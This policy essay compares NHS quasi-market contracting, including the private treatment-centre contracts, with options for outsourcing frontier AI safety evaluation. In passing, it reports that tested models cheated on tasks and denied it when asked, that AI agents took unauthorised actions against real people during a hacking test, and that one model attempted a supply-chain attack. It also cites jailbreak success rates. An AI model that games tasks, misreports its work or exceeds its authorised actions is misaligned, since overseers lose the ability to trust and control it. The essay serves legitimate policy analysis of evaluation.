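# Competition between public and private providers in the NHS as a precedent for contracting out AI safety evaluation

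## What is a quasi-market, and what would one for AI safety testing look like?

In a quasi-market, the government pays for a service and separate providers, public or private, compete to supply it. Britain's best-known example is the National Health Service (NHS), the tax-funded system that gives patients most care free of charge. Since 1991 British governments have made public hospitals compete for NHS money, first with one another and later, in England, with private companies. Governments that want to know whether powerful AI models are dangerous now face a similar choice between employing their own testers and paying outside bodies to do the testing. Some of the most skilled outside bodies are the companies that build the models. The NHS's record is relevant because hospital care, like AI testing, is a complicated service whose quality is hard for the buyer to judge.

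### Purchasers and providers

Before 1991, a district health authority held the money for its area's hospital care and also managed the hospitals. *Markets and Contracting in Health Care* (Robinson and Le Grand, 1994) describes how the reform of 1 April 1991 separated these two jobs. The authorities kept the money and became purchasers, which the NHS also calls commissioners. Some family doctors also became purchasers, with budgets for part of their own patients' hospital care. The hospitals became NHS trusts, which stayed in public ownership but set their own pay and staffing and were funded through contracts with purchasers.

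The economist Julian Le Grand developed most of the theory behind this, in a 1991 article and a 1993 book with Will Bartlett. According to Kakubava's *Can Markets Benefit Public Health Services?*, they called these arrangements markets because competing providers replace a state monopoly, and "quasi" because they differ from ordinary markets in several ways. In *Quasi-Market versus State Provision of Public Services* (2011), Le Grand says the main difference is that the state supplies the money. The user, or an agent acting for the user, still chooses the provider, which may be a profit-making firm, a charity or a public body. With school vouchers, for example, parents choose the school and the state pays it a fixed sum.

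Le Grand argues that competition gives hospitals a reason to improve, because they lose money with each patient who goes elsewhere. A hospital with a fixed budget can ignore unhappy patients. Allen (2013), in *An economic analysis of the limits of market based reforms*, gives two relevant reasons not to use an ordinary market. The English public believes people should get care they could not afford to buy, and patients cannot gather and understand enough information to judge what they are buying. The quasi-market was supposed to use public funding to protect fairness and competition to improve efficiency. Allen concludes that it mostly did not work and that a hierarchy suits the NHS better.

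A purchaser can be separate from providers without those providers competing, though people often conflate the two ideas. *Commissioning healthcare for people with long term conditions* (Porter, Mays and colleagues, 2013) points out that a purchaser can be useful without competition, for instance because it can plan services without having to protect hospital jobs. A government could likewise set up one body to decide which AI tests the public needs and then give all the work to a single public laboratory.

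### The conditions for success

Bartlett and Le Grand wrote *The Theory of Quasi-Markets* when most of the reforms had barely begun and nobody could measure results, so they asked what conditions a quasi-market would have to meet to succeed. In *The Other Le Grand?*, Greener and Powell (2009) later assessed Le Grand's own policy proposals against these conditions, of which they counted six. Other writers count five because they treat uncertainty as part of transaction costs.

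The first condition is a market with many purchasers and many providers, or at least room for new providers to enter. A town with one general hospital does not meet this condition, because a purchaser that dislikes the hospital's emergency care has nowhere else to send emergency patients.

Both sides also need accurate, independent information on cost and quality, so the provider can set a sensible price and the purchaser can tell whether it got what it paid for. In an early survey that Robinson and Le Grand cite, over 90% of district health authorities said that late and poor data from hospitals was a major difficulty.

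Transaction costs are the costs of running the market: finding a provider, writing the specification, negotiating, then monitoring and renegotiating. They should not exceed what competition saves. Porter and colleagues found that a single new service in Somerset, which sent stroke patients home early with support, took up most of a manager's working year.

Uncertainty raises those costs. Nobody knows in January how many people will break a hip by December, so the parties either try to write every contingency into the contract, which is expensive, or leave gaps that one of them can exploit. In 1991–92 they mostly left gaps. Block contracts, which pay an annual fee for access to a range of services, made up about 94% of the value of contracts for acute hospital care.

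The motivation condition requires providers to care at least partly about money and purchasers to care about users. A hospital that gains nothing from extra income will not try hard to win a contract. Early NHS trusts were close to this position because they could not keep any surplus they made.

Finally, providers should have no reason to cream-skim, which means taking the cases that cost less than the price paid for them and leaving the rest to others. If a hospital gets the same sum for every hip replacement, it makes money on a fit sixty-year-old and may lose money on a frail patient with heart disease.

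Porter and colleagues followed the purchasing of diabetes, stroke and dementia care in three parts of England from 2010 to 2012, using 124 interviews and observing 27 meetings. None of the six projects they followed met all of these conditions. Purchasers hardly ever changed provider. They discussed problems with the one they had, partly because they needed its knowledge to do their own job. The researchers did not see the financial negotiations, so they may have underestimated how hard the bargaining was. But they had chosen their areas from among the better performers, and even there the findings give little reason to expect a market to appear once the law permits it.

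They also added a condition that Bartlett and Le Grand had not spelled out. The service must be divisible into units that a contract can describe. A cataract operation is such a unit, but dementia care, which lasts for years and involves several organisations, is not. It is an open question which of the two an AI safety test resembles.

### Competition for the market and in the market

*Public service markets* (Dassiou, Langham and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual terms for two kinds of competition between providers. In "competition in the market", several approved providers operate at the same time and each user picks one. In "competition for the market", providers bid for a contract from a public body, which buys on behalf of the users, and the winner does the work. The two can be mixed, as when a council hires several home-care firms and lets each elderly resident choose among them. Mays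 (2011), in *Is there evidence that competition in healthcare is a good thing?*, notes that the NHS has used both kinds.

A hospital that competes in the market can lose patients at any time, whereas a firm that has won a five-year contract doesn't face its rivals again until the contract ends, and by then it has staff, equipment and knowledge of the job that a newcomer lacks. Robinson and Le Grand nevertheless favoured longer contracts, because constant renegotiation is so expensive. As safeguards, they wanted a regulator that compares each provider with the average of the others and a believable threat that a new provider could take over the work.

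Allen explains that, in theory, quality is worse when purchasers and providers negotiate prices, because a provider can cut costs on whatever the purchaser cannot observe. England therefore phased in a tariff from 2003–04, under which the government fixed the price per case so that hospitals would compete on quality alone. Even with a fixed price, hospitals can skimp on what purchasers cannot observe.

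Much of the NHS evidence comes from competition in the market, where patients choose among hospitals at fixed prices. A government that invited bids for AI testing would be running competition for the market, in which it would choose the provider itself and no one would have the patient's role. The closest match to AI testing in Dassiou and colleagues' scheme is probably the probation service, which the people subject to it may not want and which exists largely to protect others. Findings that patient choice raised or lowered hospital quality therefore cannot simply be applied to AI contracts. The NHS's experience with tenders is more relevant, even where there is less evidence.

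### What an AI evaluation is

An evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or tests the safeguards around it. Suppose the worry is that a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. The evaluators first turn the worry into a question an experiment can answer, such as whether people who use the model do better at a relevant task than people who do not. Subject specialists help write the task. The evaluators then look for the prompts and software tools that get the best performance from the model, a step called elicitation. They run the trial and interpret the result.

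The buyer receives a report that gives the method, some measured rates and usually a judgement about what they mean. The testing company Gray Swan publishes such reports. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the November 2026 entry for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon puts the chance of success at 5.7% for a first attempt to get round the model's safeguards and obtain help with chemical weapons. The same model cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks. Public bodies produce evaluations too, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models itself. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI gave five models cybersecurity tasks, that all five cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

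Other products go by similar names. OpenAI separates independent evaluations from methodology reviews, in which outsiders check how the company assesses risk, and from sessions in which specialists try the model on real tasks from their field. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, also distinguishes checking a developer's tests from running new ones. A purchaser would have to specify which of these it wanted.

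A low rate can mean that the model is safe or that the test was weak. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that people can also prompt or train a model to hide what it can do. The information condition is therefore hard to meet. Huo (2026) also finds many open questions about the state of the science and the independence of the field in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

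### Who should make the tests

The fullest attempt to divide up the work is the 2025 memo by Thurnherr and colleagues. Its subject is the design of evaluations more than the running of them, though they concede that the line between the two is blurry. They distinguish four arrangements:

- A public institute such as AISI designs the test alone. This is best for secrecy and independence, but it is expensive and does nothing to help other evaluators grow.
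- The institute works jointly with contracted experts. It gains specialist skill and keeps oversight, and pays for that in coordination.
- The institute, or an AI company, gives grants to outside groups that work on their own. More people try more methods, with less control over quality.
- AI companies design the tests themselves. They have the expertise and can do it cheaply, but they have an interest in favourable results.

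To choose who should make a test, they ask who is capable of making it and then which of those candidates are suitable. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons may need classified information and deep access to the model's workings, so they would keep it inside government. If a test only checks whether a model helps with unclassified information, they would fund several outside groups and perhaps require the companies to build tests too.

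In the longer run, they want a market. They argue that having more evaluators compete could raise quality and would leave the country less exposed if budget cuts hit the public institute. The government could help by accrediting evaluators, publishing free testing tools and negotiating access to models on evaluators' behalf. The claim about quality is a conjecture, and it is the part of the memo that the hospital evidence bears on most directly.

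### Three forms a government market could take

In the simplest form, a government body decides which tests it needs, and only independent organisations bid to carry them out. The bidders could include Apollo Research, METR and Gray Swan, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists among the existing private auditors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) separates tests by a developer, tests by the developer's contractors and tests by true third parties, who are valuable because they have no commercial tie to the developer. A firm paid by the government could belong to the last group. It would still need access to the models, which companies now grant voluntarily, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

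A similar idea is already before the US Congress. The FRONTIER Act, which an opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports, would license independent verification organisations to judge whether companies' safety frameworks work. Licensing is different from tendering. If the developers then chose among the licensed bodies, there would be competition in the market, with the company being examined choosing its examiner as a patient chooses a provider.

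In the second form, a public institute has to compete for the work. This is closest to what England did from 2003, when it contracted privately run surgical centres to treat NHS patients alongside public hospitals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) credits two public institutes, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, with finding safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. But AISI could not fairly bid for contracts that it also awarded, so another public body would have to act as purchaser, and it would need enough expertise to judge the bids.

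In the third form, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, bid to test their rivals' models. OpenAI and Anthropic did part of this in 2025, when they evaluated each other's publicly available models. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* lists self-preservation and support for human misuse among the things Anthropic looked for. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, the purpose was to find blind spots in each company's own testing. The two also came close to a deal to stress-test each other's systems, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Fortune reported that Elon Musk wants to go further and give competitors a week or two with each new model before release, with the government stepping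 in only if a company ignores a problem that others have flagged. He argues that officials who are not building frontier AI will find it hard to know what is safe to release.

These are exchanges between companies, with no public tender and no fee from the state. Nobody appears to have proposed that a government use competitive bids to pay developers to test one another, so the third form is only a possible design. It would put the strongest technical teams to work for the public, but it would also give a company early access to a competitor's unreleased product and pay that company to write a report that could delay the launch.

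## Who tests frontier AI models now, and who pays?

At the end of 2026, only the first of these three forms exists, with a few governments paying independent groups for a few pieces of work. For most testing, either public institutes test the models at the taxpayer's expense, or developers hire private testers or give them access without paying them. The developer can refuse in nearly all of these cases. This has no real counterpart in the NHS, where a purchaser does not need a rival hospital's consent to pay for an operation.

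### The public institutes

Britain set up AISI in 2023. The institute decides what to test for and the government pays, but no law requires companies to hand over their models. The leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models before release (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Good access includes much more than a customer gets. When Anthropic and OpenAI worked with the institute on their models' safeguards in 2025, they gave it non-public tools and details of how the safeguards worked.

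Developers that publish their model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot refuse testing, because anyone can download and run the model. The British and American institutes jointly tested one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3, in July 2026 and found it worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. AISI separately found that two other recent open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. So for now, the models that the institutes can test without permission are less capable than the leading closed ones.

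During a routine test of hacking ability in 2026, AI agents run by AISI took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its test environment, and in October published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack. A private contractor would run the same risk, and a government that hired one would have to decide in advance who is responsible for any damage.

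CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It was already working with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do without them. Staff from other parts of government can take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

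On 29 September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The centre's name therefore changed from CAISI to CAISSI. It used the new name on 24 November in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on draft guidance about measuring how much a model adds to what people can do. Bills and papers written before the order call it CAISI.

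NIST's official description of the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers two different jobs. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified tests for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and helps to secure American dominance of international standards. No developer pays it or chooses it. But officials who have to promote an industry have some reason to avoid embarrassing it, and public ownership doesn't remove that conflict of interest.

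The US government has also asked for more time with new models. An executive order of June 2026 requests up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). Officials later finished the framework for these previews, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The process is voluntary, according to *Trump's new AI executive order* (Williams, 2026), so a developer that wants to release sooner can decline.

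### The models withheld from AISI

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The official said this was its policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

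Anthropic appears to have followed the policy already. It had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to some American organisations while it worked with the government on wider access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the White House request with three other models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

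On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn its request. American developers could again give AISI early access without going against the White House, according to the Reuters report *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) in The Straits Times. By then the three September models had been out for 19 days. AISI could still examine them, but not in time to find problems before release, which is the main purpose of early access. The reversal also left companies free to choose whether to share their models.

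The two governments had once worked together much more closely. In November and December 2024, under the previous American administration, their institutes published the results of joint tests they had run on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before each model's release. Neither country needed a new law to start that cooperation or to interrupt it, and AISI had no legal right to lose in September 2026.

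Outsourcing would probably not have helped. A private evaluator working for the British government would have needed the same models from the same two companies, and the White House could have asked those companies to withhold them from it too. An evaluator based in the United States might have fared better, but only if American officials let it share its findings with the British government. Britain could require testing before a model is sold there, but a developer that the American government had asked to withhold its model might respond by delaying the British launch. Even compulsory testing would therefore depend partly on the American government.

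### Evaluators that developers choose

Private evaluators depend on developers for access and often for income. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes two usual arrangements. A developer may agree to let an outside group test a model, or it may commission the test and pay for it. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, works under the first arrangement. It is funded by donations and takes no fee from developers for its evaluations, but it relies on them for access to models. Payment creates a conflict of interest, but an evaluator that takes no fee can still lose access if the developer dislikes the result.

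Developers can do much to determine when a test happens, what it covers and what is published afterwards. Companies have reportedly limited what evaluators could learn about a model and given them very little time to finish. Evaluators usually get non-public access under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, as *Frontier AI Auditing* explains. This control affects how much anyone can conclude from a clean result. The same paper proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out serious deception by the company. It places the best current practice at the lowest level and considers the top two technically out of reach for now.

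In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" independent evaluators in their laboratories, with privileges like those of employees and access to models before deployment. If the companies keep the promise, it could ease the two most common complaints, which are limited access and short deadlines. It would not by itself give anyone else a say in choosing the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence, and they worry that embedding will make it seem normal for companies to set the terms.

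Anthropic then partnered with Accenture, the consulting firm, to create a full-service evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues cite the arrangement as a case of a company commissioning and paying for its own evaluation. The two companies also announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, Anthropic's model, so a bad report on Claude could hurt Accenture's other business. American law deals with a related problem in accounting by barring auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues want the same rule for AI evaluators. That rule might not cover Accenture's work on Claude adoption, because the customers for that work are businesses that use Claude rather than Anthropic itself.

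Other developers have made looser promises. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Kalkar and colleagues regard the accord as an official endorsement of self-regulation.

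### Testing that governments buy

Governments do pay outsiders for some of this work, but the sums are modest and much of the money goes to research.

AISI mostly gives grants. In October 2024 it offered researchers in universities, companies and charities up to £200,000 each for work on the safety of AI in wider society, and it later chose 20 of them. The next month it offered bounties for new tests of dangerous abilities and for the software that lets a model act as an agent. It has also paid Epoch AI, a research group, to study what AI researchers expect from the automation of their own field. AISI's largest published sum is £27 million, including money from outside partners, for the Alignment Project. The project funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, and announced its first 60 grants in February 2026. Very little of this work is testing that a purchaser could specify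 and compare between bidders. The funding resembles the grants in Thurnherr and colleagues' scheme.

The American institute tried another approach. In February 2025, Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, announced that the institute (then under a different name) had chosen it as its first approved third-party evaluator. Developers could choose whether to have Scale test their models, using methods it would develop with the institute, and whether to share the results with the government. The institute was endorsing Scale more than buying its services.

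Four months later Meta, which builds frontier models itself, paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive left to work for Meta. Scale had been independent of all the developers when the government picked it, so checking independence only at selection is not enough. A purchaser that wants an evaluator to stay independent for five years needs a right to end the arrangement if the evaluator's ownership changes.

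The European Union's approach is the closest to NHS tendering. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. It divided the work into six lots, most of which covered a specific type of risk, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. This is competition for the market, with a separate contest for each lot. Splitting the work lets small specialists bid for the part they know and makes the buyer less dependent on a single firm.

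Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so and demand access from the developer. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Britain and the United States have no equivalent power. A contract to test a model binds the government and the evaluator, but not the developer that owns the model. A hospital that wins an NHS contract for hip operations needs staff, theatres and patients, whereas an evaluator that wins a contract to test a frontier model also needs the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.

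### What American law requires

American legislators have mostly chosen to license or regulate private checkers and leave the buying to companies. Kalkar and colleagues list the measures as they stood in October 2026. The main ones are these:

| Measure | Status | What it asks of developers | Who approves the checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | A yearly independent audit for large frontier developers from 2028 | No named body; auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies |
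| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | Nothing compulsory | The state's Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | Nothing compulsory; a pilot scheme | The Department of Consumer Protection, up to five bodies |
| Great American AI Act | Draft in Congress, June 2026 | Audits of frontier models twice a year | CAISI |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress, July 2026 | Assessment of very large frontier developers every six months | The Department of Commerce |

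Under California's law, an organisation can become an independent verification organisation (IVO) if it shows expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. In Connecticut, a company that passes a check can use the result as supporting evidence if somebody sues it. This gives companies a reason to take part, which might bring in business for the checkers, but it also makes a pass worth money to them, so they have a reason to look for a lenient checker.

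Only Illinois has made outside audits compulsory. Its law requires auditors to be financially independent of frontier companies but names no public body to approve them. If the developer hires and pays the auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, "independent" has to mean something like owning no shares in the company and having no other business with it. An audit also need not include new tests of a model, because the auditor could just check the company's own assessment of catastrophic risk.

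The two federal proposals would create a nationwide licensed market. The Great American AI Act would also override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This protection would help small evaluators that could not survive a large claim, but it would remove one of the few penalties for careless work. If the tested company controls the evaluator's fee and next contract, neither would replace that penalty.

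Anthropic has proposed a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled weapon or a loss of control that could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues object that this would let the industry define what evaluators look for and leave more common harms unexamined. They want IVOs to also assess everyday uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Their objection is reasonable for IVOs in general, but it applies less to a public contract specifically to test for dangerous abilities.

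In Kalkar and colleagues' account of these measures, the state decides who may carry out evaluations, but no public body picks the evaluator for a particular developer. The company appears to choose among the approved bodies.

### Should the tested company choose and pay?

Critics compare this arrangement with the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to rate how safe each one was. A security with the top rating, AAA, was much easier to sell. Kalkar and colleagues write that if one agency would not give that rating, the bank could go to another that would. Each agency knew that it would lose customers if it judged strictly. Risky loans ended up with top ratings, and investors who had relied on those ratings lost heavily when house prices fell. Governments recognised the agencies throughout, which is why the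 comparison worries people who would license AI evaluators and then let developers choose among them.

The credit-rating problem is more of a risk under the coming audit laws than in AI testing today. A bank needed a rating to sell its product, but a frontier developer in the United States can usually release a model without any outside evaluation. It has little reason to look for a lenient evaluator when it can skip the test or keep the report private. Complaints about AI testing so far have mainly been about access, deadlines and publication, which is consistent with this. Compulsory audits would change the incentives. Once Illinois requires a yearly audit, or Congress requires two, developers will need an evaluator's approval on a schedule, and evaluators will compete to give it.

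AISI and CAISI both test AI models, and neither is an AI company or a vendor selected by one. CAISI alone had done more than 40 evaluations by May. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it asserts that safety claims for AI rest "entirely" on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. But a weaker form of the objection applies to both institutes, because they still need the developer's agreement to see an unreleased model.

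Those who favour private evaluators reply that the state can't do the work alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that a market of private auditors would avoid relying entirely on governments to have enough expertise, capacity and speed. Kalkar and colleagues, who are much more critical of the companies, also want to spare taxpayers the cost, and they note that salary caps and funding restrictions can hold back a government body. Both groups have a stake in the answer. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and the safety-certification company UL Solutions co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, and all three organisations could find work in such a market. Kalkar and several of her colleagues work for organisations devoted to AI evaluation. To its credit, *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies that pay them.

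A shortage of public money justifies charging developers for evaluation, but not letting them choose the evaluator. A regulator could choose the evaluator and bill the developer, and Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund for this purpose. The shortage of qualified evaluators is harder to solve. Many of them are current company staff or contractors, and even the independent ones tend to share friends, professional networks and ideas about AI risk with the people whose models they test. A government that chose the evaluators itself would have the same small group to choose from.

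## How did England make NHS hospitals compete with private providers?

England first brought private companies into the NHS in a second round of market reforms, from 2002. It did so largely because it was short of surgical capacity, much as governments are now short of AI evaluators.

### Public hospitals against one another, 1991 to 1997

The first round, usually called the internal market, covered the whole United Kingdom. The buyers were health authorities and family doctors with budgets (GP fundholders). Nearly all the sellers were public hospitals. Lewis (2020), in *Government and NHS reform since the 1980s*, finds that the Conservative government did little to encourage private providers. Alain Enthoven, the American academic who advised on the changes, argued that his model could work without a private sector.

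Buyers and hospitals negotiated prices because the government set no national price list. Their contracts covered price and volume but, apart from waiting times, mostly left out quality, according to *Competition in health care* (Propper, 2018). Health authorities would have struggled to compare hospitals on quality anyway, because no directly comparable figures existed.

Competition stayed weak, and most authorities kept buying from the hospitals they already used. Fundholders seem to have got better deals, and Propper suggests two reasons. They could put any savings into their own practices, whereas an authority had to break even each year. They also did not have to maintain a full local hospital service, while an authority that moved routine work elsewhere might have endangered the hospital it relied on for emergencies. A government agency buying AI tests would be more like the authorities.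 It probably could not keep its savings, and it would hesitate to drop an evaluator it might need the following year.

Labour won the 1997 election and abolished both the competition for contracts and fundholding.

### Tariffs and patient choice in the 2000s

Within a few years Labour had changed course. Patients could wait more than a year for planned surgery, and in 2000 the government promised to cut the maximum wait from 18 months to six by the end of 2005. It spent more, punished hospitals that missed their waiting-time targets, and revived competition. This second round of competition was limited to England because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which by then ran their own health services, rejected the market reforms.

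Local public bodies called primary care trusts became the main buyers, but patients now influenced where the money went. From January 2006 they could choose among at least four providers for a first appointment with a specialist, and from 2008 they could go to any hospital in England. The tariff, which the government intended to cover about 65% of hospital activity, stopped hospitals from undercutting one another for most of this work. The government also set up the NHS Choices website, where patients and their GPs could look up the kind of hospital data that buyers in the 1990s had lacked.

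Hospitals also had stronger reasons to care about income. Those that managed their money and waiting lists well could become foundation trusts, which could keep any surplus. The government gave every hospital a star rating that depended heavily on its finances. The chief executive of a hospital with no stars risked losing the job, according to *Does Competition from Private Surgical Centres Improve Public Hospitals' Performance?* (Cooper, Gibbons and Skellern, 2016).

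### How the government bought the first private centres

The independent sector treatment centres (ISTCs) were privately run, treated only NHS patients, and did routine planned surgery and diagnostic tests. The NHS had long bought operations from private hospitals, but local purchasers had arranged those deals as needed. The Department of Health bought treatment from the ISTCs centrally and in bulk.

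In October 2002 the Department of Health asked regional health authorities to work out, with their primary care trusts, where they would miss the 2005 waiting-time targets. The authorities reported gaps in many places, especially for cataract and orthopaedic surgery. In December the Department invited bids, naming only broad regions and leaving bidders to find premises. It announced most of the preferred bidders in September 2003, and the first treatment centre opened in Daventry the next month. The first wave eventually had 27 centres. Most opened in 2005 or 2006, and many were beside an existing NHS hospital.

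The regional estimates proved unreliable. The Department of Health's *Government's Response to the Health Committee's Report on Independent Sector Treatment Centres* (2006) concedes that some primary care trusts changed their requirements after the Department had picked a preferred bidder, which made it harder to get good terms. The Department cut the first wave from about 250,000 operations a year to about 170,000.

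NHS hospitals do not appear to have been able to bid. Anderson, who was the Department's commercial director, writes in *Independent Sector Treatment Centres* (2006) that the Department invited bids from the independent sector, which means private firms and charities. NHS hospitals could run their own treatment centres outside the tender, and one Surrey trust's existing partnership with the private company BUPA served as the programme's pilot. So public and private providers ended up competing for patients but not for these contracts.

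Seven companies won 25 of the 27 contracts listed in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *£217m for operations that never happened* (2011), which compiled the list from official figures. Ramsay alone won nine.

### What the contracts promised

On average, the Department paid the companies 11.2% more than it calculated the same work would cost in the NHS. It said this was because the companies had to put up buildings, recruit staff from outside the NHS, cover the cost of bidding and pay taxes that NHS hospitals do not pay. It also pointed out that the NHS had traditionally paid private hospitals at least 40% more than its own costs when it bought operations ad hoc.

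Prices varied around the average. A chain of mobile cataract units charged nearly 10% less than the NHS cost, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (2004). The minister also warned that the centres' prices were not directly comparable with the NHS tariff, because they included varying amounts of outpatient and follow-up care. The centres could also turn away sicker patients, so even prices adjusted for the care included would not have been for the same work.

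The contracts were "take or pay", so the Department paid for an agreed volume of operations whether or not the patients came. Without that guarantee, a company would have wanted a higher price or might not have built the centre. But GPs and patients were free to choose other hospitals, so the Department could end up paying for operations that were never done.

The Bureau put the total value of the contracts at £1.48 billion and found that the NHS had used 85% of it. The unused part came to £217 million. That is a net figure. A few centres did more work than their contracts required, and without them the shortfall would have been about £23 million larger. Use varied widely between centres, as these examples from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism show:

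| Centre | Contract value | Share used | Price at which the NHS had to buy the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Manchester | £86.3m | 56% | No agreement |
| North East London | £110.0m | 71% | £10.6m |
| Shepton Mallet, Somerset | £111.6m | 79% | £9.9m |
| Nottingham | £210.4m | 95% | £41.4m |
| Cheshire and Merseyside | £112.8m | 100% | £33.3m |
| Clifton Park, Yorkshire | £43.0m | 141% | £8.0m |

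The guarantee added more to the cost of each operation than the premium did. If the NHS paid 11.2% extra for every contracted operation and used only 85% of them, each operation performed cost about 31% more than the NHS equivalent. That is not far below the 40% premium that the Department was proud of avoiding.

The Department already knew about the problem in 2006, when it reported that the NHS was using 84% of the contracted work. It called this rate high but listed remedies, such as moving unused operations to later years or extending contracts. The Bureau's figure five years later was almost the same.

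A guaranteed volume of AI tests would carry a similar risk. If the government promised an evaluator twenty tests of unreleased models a year and developers withheld their models, the government would still have to pay. The risk would come from developers rather than from the choices of patients and GPs, because the government would decide which tests to run.

Under 14 of the contracts, the NHS had to buy the centre's premises when the contract ended, and under two more it had the option. The total came to £186.2 million, according to *Get the data* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2011). In 2009 a minister had put the bill for the whole programme at £229 million if the NHS let the contracts lapse, according to *NHS faces £229m loss in new ISTC fiasco* (Shifrin, 2009).

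Without this clause, companies would have had to recover the whole cost of buildings that would last for decades within their five-year contracts. Buying a building also let the NHS hand it to another operator. But the clause moved most of the risk of a badly placed centre from the company to the taxpayer, and it gave the NHS a reason to renew a contract it might otherwise have ended.

The companies could not hire clinical staff from the NHS, a rule the Department called "additionality". Patients would have gained little if the new centres had hired surgeons and nurses from nearby NHS hospitals. The companies therefore recruited abroad, and most of their doctors had trained elsewhere in Europe.

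The rule raised the companies' prices, and the Department later admitted that the rule had kept the centres apart from the rest of the NHS and slowed the spread of good practice. For the second wave of centres, launched in 2005, the Department kept the ban only for professions in short supply and let all NHS staff work at the centres in their spare hours. The new centres also had to help train NHS staff, which had not been a general duty in the first wave, as the Health Foundation's *Independent Sector Treatment Centres* notes.

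The additionality rule, which barred private providers from hiring NHS staff, was possible because Europe had trained surgeons to spare. If a government barred its contractors from hiring AISI's testers, they would have far fewer qualified people to recruit.

By 2009 the premium had gone too. New contracts paid no more than NHS rates, according to Public Finance (2009).

### The parliamentary inquiry of 2006

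The House of Commons Health Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, investigated the programme while most of the first centres were still new. It published its report in July 2006, and the government replied in October.

The MPs could not establish whether the centres were good value. The Department would not show them the contract details or explain how it had worked out the equivalent NHS cost. It said this information was commercially sensitive, as Public Finance (2006) had reported that April. In its reply, the government pointed to the average premium of 11.2% and again compared it with the higher prices of ad hoc purchases.

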